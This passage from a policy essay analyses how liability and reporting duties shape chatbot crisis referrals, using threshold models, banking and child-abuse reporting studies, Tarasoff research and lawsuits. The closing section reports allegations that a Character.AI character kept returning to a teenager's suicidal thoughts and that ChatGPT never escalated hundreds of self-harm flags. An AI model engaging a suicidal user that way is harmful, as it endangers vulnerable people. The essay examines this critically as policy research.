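| Positive predictive value | about 19% | about 4.5% | about 0.9% for the added alarms |

The looser setting produces about 111 more false alarms for each additional case it finds. It is therefore worth choosing only if missing someone at risk is more than about 111 times as bad as referring someone who is not. The overall positive predictive value only partly reflects this tradeoff. At the looser setting, 4.5% of all alarms are correct, but fewer than 1% of the added alarms are. Colorado's proposed rules would require operators to report only the overall figure.

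Including a hotline number in a reply may be worthwhile even with 111 false alarms. Seyedsalehi and Fazel describe an economic study of suicide prediction in American primary care, which found that safety planning with follow-up phone calls was cost-effective even if only 0.8% of flagged patients later attempted suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources, the minimum was 1.7%. These figures concern later attempts rather than current risk, so they do not apply directly to the example. But they show that a response can be worthwhile when more than 99 in 100 alarms are false, as long as a false alarm does little harm.

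If a missed case is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary police visit, the threshold for sending police is nearly 5%, roughly fifty times the 0.1% that might suit a hotline notice. Sending police in response to all the added alarms would mean 111 needless visits for each person found. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) proposes that a human review every case before a company refers a conversation to the authorities, partly because outcomes such as arrest are hard to reverse. It also proposes limiting these referrals to serious harm and having companies disclose in advance which facts decide them.

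The example counts each user once, but many detectors score each message separately, so a user's chance of being wrongly flagged at least once grows with each message. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, someone who sends 50 messages about meal planning has a 22% chance of seeing at least one crisis notice.

Even the looser setting misses 75 people, and only referring everyone would miss no one. If the expected liability for those 75 exceeds what the operator earns from a group of users, excluding the group is cheaper than serving it at any threshold. A penalty for misses can therefore lead operators to exclude users as well as to make unnecessary referrals. Kaveladze and colleagues call refusing to engage with users in crisis a missed opportunity to help people in urgent need, but the operator pays no penalty for that either.

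### When more reports carry less information

American banks already have a similar duty to report transactions that they find suspicious. Regulators fine them for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting a lawful transfer. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) models a bank that sees an imperfect signal about each transaction. The bank files a report when the probability of laundering, multiplied by the chance that the government uncovers it and by the fine, exceeds the cost of filing.

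If fines are very low, the bank does not monitor its customers. If fines are moderate, it monitors them and reports only the suspicious transfers, which is what the government wants. If fines are too high, it reports everything, and investigators learn no more than if it had reported nothing. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank has spent money on monitoring and filing.

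Takáts found the American record consistent with the model. Banks' reports grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, as fines rose. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, and Takáts describes the evidence as scattered.

The model fits third-party reports better than crisis referrals, because someone has to investigate a report. Nobody investigates a hotline notice, but the user has to read it, and may stop reading such notices after several unnecessary ones. Takáts suggests that customers similarly ignore product warnings when there are too many. Chatbots are in one respect more exposed to this problem than banks, because adding a hotline number to a reply costs practically nothing. The cost of filing restrains banks, and Takáts expected cheaper filing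 to lead to more excessive reporting.

### What a law leaves unmeasured

The operator also decides how much work to put into the rest of the reply. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may work harder on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In their main model, all tasks draw on the same supply of effort, so working harder on a rewarded task makes the others harder to do.

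"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" models a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. The best contract pays a fixed fee and no bonus for punctuality, since any bonus would draw all the contractor's effort away from the details. The proof assumes that the contractor will do some careful work without a bonus. That assumption seems fair for many developers, because they don't want their users to die.

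A duty to refer creates a similar imbalance, because a court can check for a hotline number far more easily than it can judge the rest of the reply. California's published count of referrals will not measure their quality either, but a high count brings no reward in itself, and a company might prefer a high or a low one. Companies have a stronger incentive to refer because they can be penalized for an omission that a plaintiff can easily prove.

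Whether care suffers depends on whether the two kinds of work compete. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward for the measured task, the numerator is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ is the benefit of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the same for unmeasured work. C₁₂ describes how much effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder, and C₂₂ describes how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should shrink, sometimes below zero. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the case for a reward is stronger.

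In chatbots, referral could plausibly either support care or displace it. Spending on detection can improve both, because a system that notices distress earlier can refer people sooner and talk to them more sensibly. But a stock message that replaces the reply leaves no room for care. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend separating the tasks where possible. One program could display the hotline number beside the conversation while the language model continues to respond. The operator would then have much less reason to let the legal duty shape the reply.

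### Reasons an operator may still aim for accuracy

The 0.1% threshold in the earlier example depends heavily on assuming that a false alarm costs the operator one cent. If one unnecessary notice in a hundred drives away a customer worth $100, each unnecessary notice costs the operator $1, and the threshold rises to about 9%. The operator of a companion app that sells intimacy may well fear interruptions more than lawsuits. If so, it will refer too few people without a legal duty. Concern for reputation probably encourages operators to refer more people, since a user's death is far more likely to make the news than an irritating notice.

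The example assumed that any miss could lead to a claim, but New York's standard requires only "reasonable efforts." An operator that has already done enough to meet that standard gains no legal benefit from lowering its threshold further. Until courts settle how much is enough, though, extra referrals are an inexpensive way to reduce the risk of liability.

Some evidence from banking suggests that oversight can improve reporting. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) studied Italian banks before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. These results may look better than Takáts's model would suggest because an inspector can examine how a bank screens its customers, while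 a fine for a missed case depends on the outcome.

Better detectors would also ease the trade-off, because they can find more people without raising more false alarms. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared three detectors on 1,800 simulated messages. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 41.9% of the crisis messages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others. A filter from Verily, the health technology company where most of the researchers work, caught 99.0% and wrongly flagged 0.8%. At a base rate of 0.15%, about 16% of the Verily filter's alarms would be correct.

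On a second collection of messages, the filter still caught 98.2% of the crises, but it wrongly flagged 14.1% of the other messages. At the same base rate, only about 1% of its alarms would be real crises. The harmless messages in the first collection were about topics like appointments, insurance and diet, which are easy to tell from a crisis. Those in the second came from a set about suicide and self-harm and are probably harder to distinguish. Nelson and colleagues conclude that false alarms rule out fully autonomous use and that a human should check the alerts. This seems right for third-party reports but too strict for a hotline number, which would arrive too late if it had to wait for a reviewer.

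### How different laws would change the rule

A safe harbour protects an operator from penalties while it meets certain conditions. Takáts proposed one for banks that report well. For an operator that meets the conditions, C_miss falls to zero and the formula gives a threshold of 1, so it makes no referrals beyond those the conditions require. The effect of a safe harbour therefore depends on its conditions. If displaying a hotline number is enough, the operator has no legal reason to do more. It has a legal reason to make its detector accurate if it must show high sensitivity and specificity on conversations that were not used to develop the detector.

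Takáts also proposed charging banks a fee for every report, including correct ones, which would raise their threshold for reporting. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole without removing the incentive. A fee might work for reports to the police, but few legislators would want to charge a company for referring a suicidal user to a crisis line.

A clinical standard, such as Oregon's rule for users who remain in crisis, can account for needless referrals as well as missed cases if experts regard needless referral as poor care. But it doesn't determine the threshold. *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk*, a systematic review, found no consensus on how accurate these instruments should be, so the reviewers chose their own minimum of 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity. A specificity of 50% would produce about 499,000 false alarms among the million users in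 the example.

Limited staff also keeps health systems from setting their thresholds too low. According to *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, health system leaders consider capacity and the effectiveness of the intervention as well as accuracy when they choose a threshold for suicide risk. A chatbot operator that displays a hotline number uses none of its own staff, because the crisis line's staff answer any calls.

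An audit of false alarms raises C_false if a bad result loses the operator money or damages its reputation. An audit of false alarms alone could push the threshold too high. The stricter setting in the example would do much better in such an audit, but it misses 225 more people, so the auditor would have to measure missed cases too.

A graded response replaces the single threshold with several. Pauker and Kassirer's model already had two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the higher one, and orders a test in between. A chatbot can use a question as the test. Suppose it asked directly about the user's safety after each of the 31,380 alarms at the looser setting, and 80% of those at risk and 5% of the others gave a worrying answer. It would then refer 1,140 people at risk and about 1,500 others. That is nearly as many correct referrals as at the stricter setting,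 with less than a third of the false alarms.

However, 285 people at risk would hide it when asked and receive nothing. A chatbot could avoid this by showing the hotline number immediately, as California's law seems to require, and using the user's answer to decide whether to do more. The escalation rules in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon are the closest to a graded response, although they do not require the chatbot to ask a question first.

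### Predictions

If operators have mainly lowered their thresholds, their chatbots should catch more indirect remarks like the meal planner's but also interrupt more novelists. Better detectors should reduce missed cases without raising false alarms. A test needs to measure both missed cases and false alarms to show which change operators have made.

If the multitask argument is right, nearly every reply to a user in crisis will come to include a hotline number, while the parts of a reply that no law measures, such as asking what stops the user from getting help, will stay the same or get worse. If both improve, work on each probably helps the other.

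Over-triggering is likely to be most common where injured people can sue over each violation, and less common under a "reasonable efforts" standard that only an attorney general enforces. Operators that offer one version nationwide are likely to build it for the strictest state, which will reduce this difference. Operators are most likely to avoid users who bring in little revenue and carry a high legal risk, and minors are the clearest example.

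Operators will probably also lower their thresholds for referrals much further than their thresholds for third-party reports, because a needless report can damage users' trust in them, which a needless hotline number rarely does. Likewise, a doctor who is liable for missed diagnoses but not for needless tests will probably order more tests than patients benefit from.

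## What reporting duties and liability did to human professionals

Doctors, teachers and therapists worked under similar duties for decades before any legislature wrote one for chatbots. The rules changed at different times in different places, so researchers can compare professionals who were subject to a duty or to lawsuits with those who were not. Economists call these natural experiments because the law, rather than the researcher, determines who is in each group.

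### Doctors whom some patients cannot sue

Defensive medicine is care that a doctor provides mainly to avoid legal trouble, such as a scan that will almost certainly find nothing but would look prudent in court. It is hard to measure because there are few settings in which some patients can sue and similar patients cannot, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

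The U.S. Military Health System, which insures active-duty personnel and their families, is one of those settings. Active-duty patients cannot sue a military hospital over their care, but their spouses and children can sue over theirs, and everyone can sue a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference and the closure of hospitals on military bases to study how the right to sue affects spending. When a base hospital closes, both groups have to go to civilian hospitals, but only active-duty patients gain a right to sue. Because both groups change hospitals, that new right is a likely reason for any difference in how spending on the two groups changes.

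Frakes and Gruber estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

They call this evidence "suggestive", and the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Military doctors treat both groups in the same wards and may not adjust their habits to each patient's legal status, which would make the estimate too low. Soldiers are also younger and fitter than most hospital patients, so a small harm from doing less could easily go unnoticed. Still, 5% is a modest difference for a comparison between full liability and none. Liability changed doctors' behavior in the direction the threshold model predicts, but most of the care they gave apparently didn't depend on it.

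### When a duty to report finds more abused children

A reporting duty is closer to the chatbot laws than a malpractice rule is, because it punishes the failure to do one specific act rather than bad care in general. The oldest large example is the duty to report child abuse. In 1962 the paediatrician C. Henry Kempe described "the battered-child syndrome", and within four years every American state had passed some form of mandatory reporting, according to ProPublica's *Mandatory reporting strains systems punishes poor families*, an investigation with NBC News. Typically, a professional who suspects abuse must tell a child protection agency, which decides whether to investigate.

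Investigators confirm (or "substantiate") a report if they find enough evidence. Researchers therefore have a verdict on each report, which they lack for chatbot alarms. The share of reports that investigators confirm is a rough positive predictive value. It is rough because investigators may reject a report either because no abuse happened or because they could not prove it, and their own biases can affect the decision, as the research organisation Child Trends notes in *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024).

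Eighteen states require every adult, not only professionals, to report suspected child abuse. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) used records of 204,414 children named in physical abuse reports in 2013. States with the universal duty did not have higher rates of total or confirmed reports. Members of the public were more likely to report there, but investigators were significantly less likely to confirm a report. That drop was almost twice as large for reports from the public as for those from professionals. In *Preventing Child Abuse*, a commentary on the study, the physician and historian Mical Raz adds that some professional groups made fewer reports in the universal states. The wider duty seems to have changed who reported more than it changed the number of abused children found.

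Ho and colleagues compared states in a single year, and those states may have differed in other ways, such as poverty or how strictly their agencies judge evidence. ProPublica cites the study as showing that universal duties led to more unfounded reports, which is a stronger claim than a one-year comparison can support. Every state already required professionals to report, so the study is evidence only about extending that duty to everyone else, not about introducing a duty where none existed.

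Child Trends looked at reports from 2019 and found no relationship between the overall likelihood that investigators would confirm a report and whether a state had a universal duty to report, required training, or allowed anonymous reports. In states with a universal duty, investigators confirmed reports of neglect alone less often than other reports. Child Trends concludes that such duties do not help people detect neglect. That goes a little far, because it describes comparing kinds of report within the same states. Neglect is hard to define and easy to confuse with poverty, so investigators might confirm it less often under any law.

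In a later conference abstract, *Examining Mandated Reporting Policies and Reports Rates and Likelihood of Substantiation*, the same team (Rosenberg, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no direct relationship between the severity of a state's penalties for failing to report and either the number of reports or the share confirmed. This is some evidence against the idea that heavier penalties automatically produce many weak reports. But prosecutions for failing to report are rare, at least in Pennsylvania, so a severe penalty may barely change what a teacher expects to happen if they don't report. The team's brief and abstract also contradict each other on training. In the brief, investigators confirmed neglect-only reports less often than others in states that require training, while in the abstract they confirmed them more often.

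### Pennsylvania and Western Australia

Before-and-after studies avoid the problem of comparing one state with another, but they have other problems. Pennsylvania changed its law after a scandal at Penn State University. Officials there had known of allegations against Jerry Sandusky, an assistant football coach, whom a jury convicted in 2012 of abusing boys over 15 years. In 2014 legislators extended the reporting duty to almost every adult who works or volunteers with children. They also broadened the definition of abuse and raised the maximum penalty for failing to report to ten years in prison.

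ProPublica and NBC News found that the number of children reported as possible victims of abuse or serious neglect rose by 72% in the five years after the changes, compared with the five years before, to nearly 200,000. Agencies dismissed the allegations for about nine in ten of these children. Caseworkers confirmed about 6,000 more children as victims than in the earlier period. On these rounded figures, for each additional victim they identified, they investigated about 13 more children without confirming abuse or neglect. They also investigated far more children for possible sexual abuse, which had prompted the law, but did not confirm more victims of it.

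Haven Evans, who worked at the state's hotline in 2015, recalled mandated reporters who admitted they were calling because of the new law and its penalties and wanted to "cover their butt." The legislature had provided no extra money for the hotline, and early that year an estimated four in ten callers hung up after waiting on hold. Takáts's model of overreporting banks would predict such defensive calls, although the evidence for them here is one worker's memory. The sociologist Kelley Fong, who interviewed professionals who had reported parents, told ProPublica that almost all of them said they had wanted to help the family. A teacher may sincerely want to help and still report on weaker evidence than before because failing to report has become riskier.

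The result was quite different in Western Australia, where a new law required professionals such as teachers, police officers, doctors and nurses to report suspected child sexual abuse. *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification* (Mathews, Lee and Norman, 2016) compared the three years before the law with the four years after. Reports by these professionals rose from an average of 662 a year to 2,448, and the number of confirmed cases doubled.

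| Sexual abuse | Western Australia, yearly average | Pennsylvania, five-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated before the change | 451 | 29,766 |
| Investigated after it | 1,363 | 42,366 |
| Confirmed before | 160 | about 10,400 |
| Confirmed after | 327 | about 10,400 |
| Share of investigations confirmed | 35%, then 24% | 35%, then 25% |
| Extra confirmed cases per 100 extra investigations | about 18 | about 0 |

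The Western Australian figures count reports by professionals under the duty, and the Pennsylvanian ones count children whoever reported them, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The share of investigations that confirmed abuse fell by almost the same amount in both places, but the number of confirmed cases doubled after one law and did not increase after the other. The share alone would therefore make the two laws look equally bad. Similarly, a falling accuracy rate in the reports that Colorado proposes to collect from chatbot operators could mean that an operator had reached many more people at risk, or that it had only raised more false alarms.

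The results most likely differ because of what professionals were doing before each law changed. In Western Australia, the law created a duty to report sexual abuse, and some teachers and nurses who had seen signs and kept quiet presumably began to report them. In Pennsylvania, many professionals already had a duty, so the 2014 changes mostly added people with less experience of abuse and gave everyone more reason to worry. Ho and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. When a duty is first introduced, professionals may find people whom nobody was helping, but each later extension may lead them to find fewer such people and raise more false alarms.

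Western Australia's agencies also coped better. The share of reports they investigated fell in the first two years, when the volume seems to have exceeded expectations, and then recovered. In Pennsylvania, overloaded investigators may have missed real abuse, so a shortage of staff may partly explain why the number of confirmed cases stayed flat. The number of children in the state who died or nearly died from abuse rose from 96 in 2014 to 194 in 2021, according to state figures. Critics suspect that weak reports crowded out urgent ones, while officials attribute the rise to better record-keeping and the fentanyl epidemic.

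Neither study had a comparison group, so other events could explain part of each result. In Pennsylvania, the scandal broke during the "before" period, and the publicity may have led people to report real cases earlier. In Australia, public attention to child sexual abuse was growing. *Reports of child sexual abuse of boys and girls* (Mathews, Bromfield and colleagues, 2017) followed the state of Victoria for 20 years. Reports that led to a finding of harm, a confirmed case or a referral to services rose twelve-fold for boys and nearly five-fold for girls. Most of the rise came between 2009 and 2012, and the researchers attribute it to a mixture of social, political and agency-related factors. Victoria already had a reporting duty by then. Western Australia's figures rose in the same years, so its new law probably does not explain all of its increase. Even without the law, relatives or neighbours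 might have reported some of the cases that teachers did.

South Australia is a rare case in which the penalty for failing to report changed while the duty stayed much the same. At the end of 2006, the state raised the penalty from $2,500 to $10,000. Mathews, Bromfield and colleagues (2015), in *Child Abuse And Neglect*, found that professionals under the duty made 1,907 reports of neglect in 2003 and 9,530 in 2009, while reports from everyone else fell. The rise looks like a response to the penalty, which affected only the professionals, but their reports dropped sharply from 2010 although the law had hardly changed. The researchers describe the penalty as "possibly a contributing factor" and suggest that the agency may also have changed how it received and coded reports. The agency investigated only 20% of the reports over the decade.

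Individual judgement may affect reporting more than any of these rules. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) compared how strongly paediatricians had to suspect abuse before reporting it in the United States, where reporting is mandatory, and in Germany, where it is not. The researchers concluded that inconsistencies within each doctor's own judgement influenced reporting more than legislation did.

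### Survivors who decide not to speak

Counts of reports and confirmed cases leave out people who stay silent because they fear a report. Most of the evidence on this silence comes from survivors of partner violence. Depending on the state, a doctor, a shelter worker or even a friend may have to report what a survivor tells them.

Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2019) report the largest survey in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*. They analysed answers from 2,462 adults who were waiting to chat with the National Domestic Violence Hotline in the spring of 2015. About 35% said they had not asked someone for help because they feared that person would have to report it. *There's no one I can trust*, the first report from the same survey, also covered 482 people under 18. Youth Today's *Domestic violence survivors say mandatory reporting laws made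 their lives worse* (2017) gives the figure for this younger group as 48%.

About 15% of the adults had been warned while asking for help that the listener would have to report what they said. Of these 341 people, 60.7% changed what they shared. About a third of those who did withheld facts or misrepresented what had happened, and almost a quarter stopped seeking help from that person or altogether. One wrote, "I did not disclose the most important problems, domestic violence and abuse." Only 2.5% told everything to trigger a report.

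For 8.2% of the adults, someone had made a report. Of this group, 51.2% said the report had made their situation "much worse", and 1.8% said "much better". Some described partners who became more violent after police came, or agencies that took children away.

These answers show that the fear exists and changes what people say, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. Everyone in the sample was seeking help from an anonymous service, which is where someone afraid of reports would go, while survivors whom a report had made safe would have less reason to use it. Only 39.7% of those invited took part. The question's wording also suggested the reason for silence, since people were asked whether they had avoided someone "because" of a legal duty to report. Lippy and colleagues disclose their own concern about state surveillance of marginalised communities, and the steps they took to limit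 that concern's influence on their analysis.

In *Mandatory Reporting of Domestic Violence*, a survey of 388 women in Kentucky shelters, almost two in five said they would have been less likely to contact a shelter if they had known that a report would follow. About 64% said the same of a doctor or nurse, and about 60% of a therapist or counsellor. But these answers were hypothetical, and all of the women had in fact gone to a shelter.

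The most direct counter-evidence comes from Norway. In *Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence*, Vølstad, Douglas and Vatnar (2025) questioned 86 victims, 39 of whom had experienced a mandatory report. Of those 39, 64% said they were better off overall, and the same share said the report had not weakened their trust in services. About four in ten described negative consequences, such as continued threats. The paper also describes an earlier Kentucky study, which found that 18 of 24 women were better off and one was worse off.

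Selection could explain much of this difference as well. Domestic violence shelters and other services recruited the Norwegian participants, nearly all of whom had left the violent relationship. But the reports also differed. In Norway, 33 of the 39 had agreed to at least one of the reports about them, and 69% said the recipient had followed up thoroughly. Norwegian law also lets professionals avert the violence by other means instead of reporting it. Reporting may do much less damage where the person has a say and gets help afterwards.

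Vølstad and colleagues cite a review that found moderate to high bias in this literature, because several studies gave more weight to a minority who opposed reporting than to the majority who supported it. The review found that victims generally supported such laws. This doesn't contradict the survey by Lippy and colleagues, since a person can support a law and still sometimes keep quiet because of it.

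There is less evidence on suicidal thoughts in particular. *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion*, a 2026 review of psychotherapy law, reports that in American studies people who knew of a duty to report were less likely to disclose suicidal thoughts and abuse. If so, a chatbot that told users it might notify someone could receive fewer of the disclosures it needs to detect a crisis.

### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

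The best-known duty for therapists began with a murder in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told his therapist that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist informed the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff. Poddar stopped seeing the therapist and killed Tarasoff about two months later, after she returned from her summer vacation.

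Tarasoff's parents sued, and in 1974 the California Supreme Court held that therapists have a duty to warn people whom their patients foreseeably endanger. The court reheard the case and in 1976 replaced the duty to warn with a wider duty to "use reasonable care to protect the intended victim". Depending on the circumstances, a therapist might meet this duty by warning the victim, calling the police or having the patient admitted to hospital. *Tarasoff* was an exception to the ordinary rule that a professional has no duty to strangers, and plaintiffs have since tried to apply it to OpenAI.

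*The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) sorts other states into those that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, those that permit therapists to break confidentiality but don't require it, and those that give no guidance. The psychiatrist Alan Stone predicted in 1976 that the duty would be a disaster because patients would no longer trust their therapists.

The economist Griffin Edwards tested a version of this prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised homicide rates by 5%. If the estimate is right, laws meant to protect potential victims led to more homicides than they prevented.

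*Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), which contains an earlier version of the study, explains how this could happen. Therapists learn of the duty and tell their patients about it, often in a form that patients sign before treatment. Some patients then hide violent thoughts, and others avoid therapy. Therapists may also turn away patients who seem dangerous. In each case, the person misses treatment that might have calmed them. In two surveys that Edwards cites, 25% and 60% of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to talk about violent or sensitive matters. Edwards cautions that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, since they wanted courts to overturn the rule.

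To estimate the effect, Edwards compared homicide rates in each state before and after its law changed, using data from 1981 to 2003. In simplified form, the model is

log(homicide rate) = α × mandatory duty + β × permissive duty + controls + state effect + year effect

The mandatory term equals 1 in years when a state required warnings and 0 otherwise, and α measures the associated change in homicides. The state effect removes lasting differences in violence between states, and the year effect removes national trends, such as the general fall in crime in the 1990s. α therefore compares the change in homicides in states that adopted the duty with the change in states that did not adopt it at that time.

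Legislators might have passed these laws because violence was already rising, which would make the laws look harmful when they were only a response. Edwards therefore looked separately at duties that judges had created, since judges were deciding civil negligence cases and rarely mentioned crime. Edwards also tested car theft, larceny and robbery, which a duty to warn should not affect, and found that the laws did not appear to raise them.

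There are still several reasons to doubt the 5%, including its size. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share is similar, killings by such people, or by those who would have been in treatment without the law, would have to rise by about half to raise total homicides by 5%. It is difficult to believe that a signed form and some extra reluctance had so large an effect.

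The result also depends on how one reads the law. Edwards counted 33 states with a mandatory duty, including Alabama and Georgia, where courts had only indicated that they would impose one in a suitable case. Johnson and colleagues note that another review counted 27. The study period also includes the crack epidemic, which hit states at different times and with different severity. Edwards tried to control for it with data on cocaine arrests and drug deaths, but these are crude measures. No one seems to have published an independent replication.

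Edwards (2013), in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, made a similar comparison for suicide and found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with duty-to-warn laws, but no effect among adults. Edwards uses teenage suicides to gauge how the threat of a report changes what patients and therapists do together, and adult suicides to gauge damage to mental health services in general. The teenage result is worrying because it agrees with the hotline survey, in which a higher share of under-18s stayed silent. But it is odd that a law about threats to other people would raise suicides only among the young. The result also creates a problem for the homicide study, which controlled for each state's suicide rate. If the laws changed suicide rates, that control could distort the study's homicide estimate.

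Clinicians seem to have feared the duty more than courts enforced it. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) reports 70 appellate cases on the duty between 1985 and 2006. Plaintiffs won six, defendants won 47, and the courts sent the other 17 back for further litigation. The search did not cover settlements or unappealed trial verdicts, which could have gone differently. By 1984 Stone had conceded that the damage to psychotherapy was less serious than he had expected.

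Soulier and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that a strict statute may protect clinicians better than a permissive one. Appeal courts sent back half of the cases from states that permitted a warning but only a fifth of those from states that required one, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. This may be because a mandatory statute defines exactly when the duty applies, typically after a threat against an identifiable person, so a therapist who never heard such a threat can get the case dismissed. If the law leaves the decision to the therapist's judgement, a plaintiff can always argue that the judgement was poor. California now combines the two approaches. According to *No duty to warn in California* (2014), a therapist there has a duty only to protect the potential victim and can choose how, but gains immunity by warning both the potential victim and the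 police.

Legislators who write chatbot laws face the same choice. A precise rule, such as showing a hotline number after an explicit statement, would make operators feel safer and might reduce defensive design. It would also give them less reason to notice our meal planner, who made no explicit statement. A vague standard, such as Oregon's "clinical best practices", requires more of operators but creates the kind of uncertainty that seems to have frightened therapists.

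How a professional carries out the duty also appears to matter. Johnson and colleagues describe research in which therapists who discussed a warning with the patient beforehand said it had either helped the relationship or left it unchanged. Warnings given without discussion damaged it. The therapists were judging their own work, but the finding agrees with the Norwegian results on consent. It also supports telling users about a possible notification before it is sent, as OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature does.

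### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Nearly all the evidence that reporting duties deter people from disclosing concerns reports to third parties. Survivors feared that police would arrest their partner or that an agency would take their children, and later patients in Poddar's position feared that a therapist would call the person they might harm. Giving a user a crisis line's phone number discloses nothing to a third party, so this evidence has little bearing on such referrals. It applies mainly to parental notification under Adam's Law, to companies that contact the police, and to Canada's bill if it means passing on conversations.

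In the survey by Lippy and colleagues, survivors avoided relatives and friends more often than anyone else, although most states place no reporting duty on them. Some survivors evidently feared a report that the law did not require. A chatbot user who sees a crisis notice might likewise assume that the company has alerted someone.

Two of the mechanisms do not depend on telling a third party, and these carry over more easily to chatbots. One is defensive medicine. A doctor may order a needless scan as protection against liability, and an operator may show a user a needless notice for the same reason. The other is avoidance. A therapist who fears liability may decline a patient with a violent history, and an operator can exclude every teenager in the country by changing one setting. Edwards could not measure how often therapists turned patients away, so the evidence that they do is mainly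 anecdotal. But avoidance would be easier for an operator, which does not have to refuse people in person and usually has no professional duty to accept them.

The largest difference is that overreacting takes more money and time for human professionals than for chatbots. A needless scan uses a machine and a technician, and someone has to pay for it. A report to a child protection agency takes a teacher's time and then an investigator's, and the problem was plain to see when Pennsylvania's hotline was overwhelmed. These demands limit overreaction to some extent, but a chatbot operator can show a crisis hotline notice for almost nothing. The 5% that liability added to hospital spending is therefore a weak guide to how many needless referrals it might add to chatbots. The increase could be far higher, and the harm from each referral much smaller.

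Chatbots also operate at a larger scale. American child protection agencies receive about 4 million referrals a year. On the estimate given earlier, more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, so sending each of them one notice would exceed that total in about a month. Two paediatricians may judge the same bruise differently, but every copy of a chatbot uses the same threshold. An operator that becomes too cautious therefore harms all its users at once, rather than only one doctor's patients.

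That uniformity has advantages if someone tests the chatbot. A researcher can send it thousands of scripted messages and measure its missed cases and false alarms, which nobody can do with Pennsylvania's teachers. An operator that finds its threshold too low can correct it in an afternoon, whereas retraining a profession takes years.

The contrast between Western Australia and Pennsylvania also suggests where to expect benefits. Some operators, perhaps including the makers of some small companion apps, offered no crisis response before the law required one. They resemble the Western Australian professionals, and a first duty could bring help to many users they would otherwise have ignored. The largest companies already showed hotline numbers before the laws took effect. For them, a further duty or a heavier penalty is more like Pennsylvania's reform and could well produce many more notices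 while finding few additional people at risk.

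## Lawsuits and FTC inquiries as pressure on design

Families were suing chatbot companies before any state required crisis referrals. An NPR review found more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI and other AI companies by early September 2026, over suicides, mass shootings and other harms (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Most concern ChatGPT.

Lawsuits show what people blame developers for, but they are poor evidence of how often chatbots do harm. Families sue after the worst outcomes, and usually only if they have found the conversations. Nobody in the cases below is suing because a chatbot gave a hotline number unnecessarily, so lawsuits, like the statutes, mostly make it expensive for developers to miss a crisis. The plaintiffs' accounts of what chatbots and companies did are allegations that no court has tested at trial.

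### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer had died by suicide that February, at 14, after months of conversations with one of the app's characters. Garcia alleges that he told the character about his suicidal thoughts and that it kept returning to the subject. In testimony to the U.S. Senate in September 2025, she said that the chatbot never told him to talk to a human being and that the platform had no way to notify an adult. She blames the company mainly for lacking a working system to detect and respond to a crisis.

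In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment, and she allowed product liability claims about the app's design. Such claims don't require proof that the company knew about this particular boy. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this case and several others, so no jury will decide whether a crisis notice would have been enough.

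Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who was 16. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), calls it the first wrongful death lawsuit against the company. Unlike Garcia, the Raines allege that detection worked. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, rating 181 of them above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025, the month he died. The parents allege that no flag ended a conversation or alerted a human.

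A single score above 90% may be weaker evidence than it looks, because so few users are at risk. Hundreds of flags on one account, at a rising rate, are much stronger evidence, but a system can detect that pattern only if it keeps its scores and adds them up. Georgia's and Colorado's rules on repeated signs of crisis address the failure to do this, while a duty to show a hotline number after each expression of crisis does not.

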